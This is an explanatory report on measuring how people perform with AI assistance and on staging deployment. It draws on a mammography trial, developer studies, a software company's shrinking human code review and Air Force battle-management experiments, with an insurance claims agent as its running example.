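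Lund University also reports that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers. This explains most of the difference in sensitivity, since the published rates imply about 338 cancers detected at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, a much larger gap than in interval cancers. Detecting more cancers is valuable if it prevents advanced disease later. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers plan to study the next screening round, the long-term rate of advanced cancers and the costs. Sensitivity did not improve for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue (90.7% with AI and 91.8% without).

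The trial tested the whole workflow, so it cannot show which part helped. It had no group in which a single radiologist worked without AI, so it cannot show how much the software made up for the missing second reader. It also had no AI-only group, so it cannot measure synergy. The researchers are now running the software on the control group's scans to compare the radiologists' performance on low-risk and high-risk examinations.

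Studying rare errors requires a very large trial. Among the more than 105,000 women in this one, there were 175 interval cancers. Severe errors were about as rare in the cost example, where the insurer's reviewers made two per 1,000 claims when working alone. To show with similar confidence that the agent does not raise that rate by more than 20%, the insurer would need a trial of roughly the same size.

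### Learning and unequal effort

People improve with practice, so a short trial may miss benefits that come later. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement during developers' first 50 hours with the main AI tool. The only developer then known to have more than 50 hours was faster with AI, and the published chart shows a speed-up of about 25% for that level of experience. After publication, a second developer told them that he too had more than 100 hours, and he had been slower with AI. Including him brings the estimated speed-up to about zero, and results from one or two people are too little evidence for planning a training programme.

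Petrick and colleagues recommend training readers before the study starts, so that they don't learn to use the AI while the researchers are measuring them. The training should match what people will get in practice. The insurer's configuration record specifies a one-day course, so a trial that gave reviewers a week of coaching would test a different configuration.

Participants know whether they have AI, and this can change how hard they try, though both groups in the study by Hong and colleagues reported similar effort and frustration. Some developers studied by METR said they had used AI more than was useful because they were in an experiment. Others in the later study said the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, a difference that a study measuring only time would miss.

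The insurer should therefore measure accuracy and time together and pay reviewers the same in both conditions. Its panel should decide the correct outcome of each test claim before the trial, so that it cannot favor decisions made with the agent.

### What carries over to a newer model

Companies can replace models faster than researchers can test them with people. During the eight weeks of the study by Hong and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers gave participants access to both, so the group with AI did not use the same tools throughout. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, even those models were about six months old. MASAI took longer, as it began enrolling women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the program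 tested in MASAI as Transpara version 1.7.0.

Some of the evidence does not depend on the model. The table shows which evidence the insurer could still use if its vendor released a new version of the model after the trial.

| Result of the old trial | Use with a new model |
|---|---|
| Test claims and the panel's decisions | Keep, unless the vendor has trained on them |
| Reviewers' accuracy without the agent | Keep for planning, and repeat on a small sample in case staff or claims have changed |
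| Variation between reviewers and between claims when they work alone | Keep for calculating the size of the next trial |
| Accuracy of the agent alone | Test again, which is cheap |
| Errors caught and right proposals rejected | Test again with reviewers |
| Augmentation, synergy and time saved | Test again with reviewers |
| Best review rule and workload | Test again if they interacted with the agent |

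The variation in how much reviewers benefit, σ²(τR), also needs to be measured again when the agent changes. A more persuasive version might help experienced reviewers and mislead new ones, even if the old version helped both equally.

For medical devices, Petrick and colleagues say that tests of the AI alone can provide a benchmark that reduces the need for clinical testing in later applications. The insurer should be careful about using tests of the agent alone to reduce testing with people, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of the agent's errors when it makes fewer.

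A direct comparison of the two versions, designed as a non-inferiority trial, would settle this. Suppose the insurer will accept the new version if reviewers using it are at most 3 percentage points less accurate than the 93.3% they reach now. For 80% power, the trial needs about 1,090 independent judgments with each version if the two are equally good, or about 570 with each if the new one is 1 point better. At six minutes per claim, the larger trial takes 218 hours, compared with 105 for the insurer's original trial (30 for the 300 claims with the agent and 75 for the 300 without it, at 15 minutes each). Having the same reviewers work with both versions, with the claims rotated as in the crossover, would make the new trial smaller.

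## Field evidence and the case for deployment

A trial with reviewers lasts weeks, but the insurer may use its agent for years. Some problems take longer than a trial to develop, or appear only when thousands of claims go through the new process.

Reviewers in the trial had six minutes for each claim, but managers may cut that time if the agent prepares claims faster than people can review them. The insurer would then be running the fast queue it had decided against.

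People also find workarounds. If reviewers have to open the policy on screen before they approve a proposal, some may open it and close it without reading, and the log would still show that everyone followed the rule.

Adjusters who rarely decide a claim from scratch may get worse at it. The insurer can check by having each adjuster decide some claims without the agent every few months. An agent that keeps notes will accumulate more of them in deployment than in any trial, and some will be wrong. The new process can also make work for other departments. If the agent's refusal letters confuse customers, the call centre gets the extra calls, and a trial in the claims office would not count them.

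### A software company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and measured their output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they go into the product.

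The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounts for only part of that increase. He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By their main estimate, AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only about 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

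The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a person's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 89% applies to early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

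The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and a lack of that knowledge might take years to cause problems.

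This was one company, with unlimited access to AI tools and a management that wanted the tools to succeed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds a weaker pattern. People typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a small number of very productive people.

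The software company based its target on merged pull requests, so it measured the increase in output but not the less thorough review. An insurer would make the same mistake if it counted only the claims each adjuster closes. It should also track how many claims a person actually examined, and the backlog in every department that handles a claim afterwards.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force runs two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers build AI tools for battle management, and military crews try them on simulated problems.

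In DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon system for each target. Seven development teams watched crews work unaided, built their tools, and then compared crews with and without them on speed, quantity and quality. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as crews alone and were about as accurate as people. Two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

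That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a crew could check. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the tools ranked their recommendations, so the quality of the top few matters most, but the published figures do not include it. Ohlund also said that about 70% of one supplier's recommendations were valid and that a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%, though the higher figure is a prediction rather than a test result.

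A general on the programme gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software took about 8 seconds to produce ten options, while the crew took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options would not have worked, such as one that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Ten options to three is a much smaller advantage than the official "30 times", and the accounts do not explain the difference.

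In DASH 3, in September 2025, people and tools made whole plans, such as one for protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans. The tools took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes.

These figures correspond to A and H in the earlier formulas, but Henley gives no figure for T, the performance of people working with the tool. The published results therefore cannot show whether officers would improve the tool's plans or make them worse.

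The comparison also favoured the software. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could read it. The simulation did not include weather, so staff had to add its effects by hand.

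The 97% is the best result of several, so it probably overestimates that tool's ability. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce viable plans 85% of the time, and judges examine 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores would average about 93% by chance. The insurer would have the same problem if it tested seven vendors' agents and quoted the winner's score, so it should test the winner again on new claims.

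The Air Force judged the plans itself. The official accounts omit how many plans it judged, what counted as viable and whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected the data on the crews' performance and workload in DASH 2. Neither the official accounts of DASH 2 and DASH 3 nor the reports in The War Zone and Breaking Defense cite an independent assessment.

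Later events have not filled this gap. After a larger experiment in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the results validated the potential of human-machine teaming, although the data were still being analyzed. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which includes the 711th Wing, co-led the next DASH event. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* cites the laboratory's own head of the project for that event's findings on workload.

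The experiments support the modest conclusion that such tools can produce many options very quickly. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. To justify using one, the Air Force would need to have officers judge plans without knowing their source, and to score crews working with the tool under the same time limit.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Between a trial and full use, the insurer can give the agent more work and authority in stages, and decide beforehand under what conditions to stop. In the first stage, called shadow running, the agent works on live claims but nobody in the claims office sees its proposals.

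| Stage | What happens | What the insurer measures | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The agent makes proposals on live claims, and adjusters decide without seeing them | Accuracy on a sample that the panel checks, and which files the agent opens | Accuracy is over 3 points lower than on closed claims, or the agent opens another customer's file |
| Limited authority | A few reviewers see its proposals on burst-pipe claims of up to $5,000 and must approve each one | Seeded errors caught, right proposals rejected, minutes per claim | Reviewers catch 22 or fewer of 50 seeded errors |
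| Wider use | All trained reviewers use it, and the insurer adds other types of claim as it tests them | The same measures, plus complaints, reopened claims, backlogs and accuracy without the agent | The same limits, or a backlog that forces reviewers to work faster than in the trial |

During shadow running, the agent's agreement with the adjusters is a poor measure of its accuracy. Adjusters alone are right on 85% of claims, so an agent that was always right would disagree with them on 15%. The panel should therefore examine the claims on which the two disagree and some of those on which they agree. This stage cannot show how adjusters would rely on the agent, because they do not see its output.

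The limit of 22 seeded errors allows for chance. Reviewers in the trial caught 60% of the agent's wrong proposals. If they still catch errors at that rate, they have less than a 2% chance of catching 22 or fewer out of 50. If their rate has dropped to 40%, the rule will stop the release about 77% of the time. With seeds in 2% of the queue, as before, each check takes 250 hours of review.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the insurer applies the rule to twelve batches of 50 seeds, it has about an 18% chance of stopping at least once even if the reviewers have not changed. When the rule triggers a stop, the insurer should pause and look for a cause rather than abandon the agent.

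An insurer with several offices can also draw lots to decide when each office starts. The offices still waiting then serve as a comparison. This would avoid a weakness in the study by He and colleagues, where developers chose when to start.

### Claims, evidence and argument

After each stage, the head of claims has to decide whether the results justify the next one. An assurance case sets out the reasons. Richard and colleagues describe it as consisting of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence relevant to those claims, and an argument for why evidence from the test supports a claim about the system in use.

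They consider the argument the weakest part of the case for deploying agents. A test examines a particular system under particular conditions, using a sample of cases and chosen measures. The argument is sound only if each of these matches actual use closely enough, which is difficult to show when an agent chooses its own sources, keeps notes or gains tools after the test. An accurate and complete test report may then no longer support the decision to deploy.

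The insurer's own documents have such a gap. Its configuration record allows 25 claims an hour, but careful reviewers in the trial took six minutes per claim, which is 10 an hour. The results therefore support use at 10 an hour. The insurer has to run a trial at the higher speed before reviewers work faster than that. If it doesn't run one, it should lower the limit in the record.

### Ten claims about agents

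For seven of the eight assumptions described earlier, Richard and colleagues propose ten claims that a developer or buyer could try to support. The table lists their claims in plainer words.

| Group | Claim | Possible method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent has a bounded role | Sample tests from a declared range of work, as makers of automated cars do | A battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road |
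| Specifiability | Testers can recognise a bad trajectory | Judge each step, or check the log against rules | Open-ended decisions may have no agreed right answer |
| Specifiability | Software checks dangerous actions before they happen | Block any tool call that breaks a precise rule | Broad goals are hard to turn into precise rules |
| Stability | Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Repeat runs to measure variation, then monitor the agent in use | A baseline that updates itself can hide a slow decline |
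| Stability | Testers can find the cause of a change | Trace and replay runs, or vary the agent's memory | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Stability | Corrections reach everything that depended on the error | Track which notes and decisions came from which | Harm can build up before every copy has the correction |
| Composability | Evidence about single agents still holds for the team | Vary how the agents connect, and attack the team as a whole | Each test covers few scenarios, and there is no common public procedure |
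| Composability | Testers can observe and test the agents' messages | Distort messages and measure what happens next | Agents write new messages as they work |
| Composability | Testers can trace a failure to its source | Plant known faults at handovers | Automatic checks can miss a well-formed but wrong message |
| Composability | Testers can detect new behaviour in the team as a whole | Monitor signs of declining stability | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

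The three specifiability claims have the most usable methods. The insurer can easily limit the agent to burst-pipe claims of up to $5,000 and check its logs against rules about the order of events. It can also put a short program between the agent and the payment tool to block any payment that a reviewer hasn't approved. Testing such a program is much easier than proving that the agent will never try to pay without approval.

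Measuring normal variation is also practical, because it only requires repeated runs. Deciding how much change should count as a warning is harder, and Richard and colleagues call it a main unresolved problem.

Testers today can only partly determine what caused a change. A log can show that the agent read a certain note before making a decision, but not that the note caused the decision. To check this, testers can run the agent with and without the note if they have a record of what was in its memory at the time.

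Methods are weakest for correction and for detecting new team behaviour. Suppose the agent notes that a contractor overcharges, summarises this in a second note and passes the summary to another agent. If a reviewer later finds that the contractor's prices were fair and deletes the first note, the second note and the other agent's copy remain, and current systems often fail to correct them.

The insurer avoids much of this by using a single agent and deleting its notes after each claim, so it has no team of agents to test and no old notes to correct. An agent with memory might be more useful, but the insurer would have to support several more assertions about it, and the methods for doing so are poor.

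Richard and colleagues expect even their narrow claims to depend on methods maturing, since many of the methods exist only in unreviewed papers and nobody has tested them in military use. They also propose no claim for supervisability, the remaining assumption. An insurer could support all ten claims and still not know whether its reviewers catch errors, so it has to add a claim about them and support it with its own trial.

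### A short case for the insurer

The insurer's assurance case could fit on one page. The figures are invented and match the earlier example of careful review.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On burst-pipe claims of up to $5,000, reviewers with the agent decide correctly at least as often as reviewers alone, at up to 10 claims an hour |
| Evidence | Reviewers decided 280 of 300 claims correctly with the agent (93.3%) and 255 of 300 without it (85%). In limited use, they caught 30 of 50 seeded errors |
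| Argument | The trial used the agent, screen and rules in the configuration record, a random sample of last winter's burst-pipe claims, and reviewers who meet the record's description |
| Remaining doubt | Severe errors were too rare to count, real errors may be harder to spot than seeded ones, reviewers may lose skill, and nobody has tested the long queues that follow a storm |
| Expiry | Six months after approval, unless the head of claims renews it on new evidence |
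| Changes that trigger a new test | A new model or tool, a new type of claim, a faster queue, or a failed check on seeded errors |

The conclusion is narrow because the evidence is limited. The difference of 8.3 points has a margin of error of about 5 points either way if the claims are treated as independent, so it supports "at least as often" but not a promise of an eight-point difference. The case also leaves out synergy, which can't be shown without results for the agent alone.

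The expiry date covers changes that nobody notices or records, such as reviewers gradually checking less. The six-month period is a judgment, since research gives little guidance on how long such evidence stays valid. The insurer might choose a shorter period if the vendor updates the agent every few weeks. The case also has to name the person who renews it, because otherwise the expiry date can pass without anyone stopping the agent.

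The insurer can also approve some changes in advance and specify the check each one requires. For example, it might allow monthly updates to the price list as long as the agent's accuracy on 200 closed claims falls by no more than 2 points. Mirto and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on such plans for medical devices that use AI. The insurer would not approve replacing the model in advance, because a new model could change how reviewers respond to the agent.

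If the insurer later lets the agent keep notes, the insurer could use another method that Richard and colleagues describe. It would keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested, run the copy on a sample of live claims, and compare the copy's proposals with those of the agent in use. If two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 4% of claims, but the copy and the agent in use disagree on 9%, the notes have probably changed the agent's behaviour, and the panel can check whether the change is for better or worse. This method works only if the vendor lets the insurer keep the old model running.

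### Deploying first and testing later

Richard and colleagues conclude that some of the evidence about agents has to come from using them, so the decision to deploy one becomes "a continuing act". An organisation could easily take this as permission to deploy now and test later. Its customers would then bear the risk of a test they did not agree to. The organisation would also have a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably, because it would already have paid for the system.

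Some evidence can come only from real use. A two-week trial is too short to measure whether adjusters lose skill over a year. The MASAI trial needed up to two years of follow-up to count missed cancers, but it still had a control group and a limit fixed in advance. An organisation can therefore collect evidence from real use without lowering its standards.

The objection is therefore right about any question that the organisation could have answered before release. One of the doubts on the insurer's list is such a question and should come off it. The insurer can simulate a storm by giving reviewers a week's backlog of closed claims, and it should do so before wider use. The possible loss of skill is different and can stay on the list. How easily the insurer can correct an error also matters. It can make up an underpayment a month later, but that does little for a family that has spent the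 month without heating.

Monitoring protects customers only if someone acts on the results. The software company could have calculated the falling share of human review from its own records, but its target did not include that share. The insurer also has to be able to stop using the agent. METR found that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and an insurer that has cut its staff of adjusters may have nobody to decide claims if it switches the agent off. It should keep enough trained people to work without the agent at least until the first renewal, and include their pay in the cost of the release.
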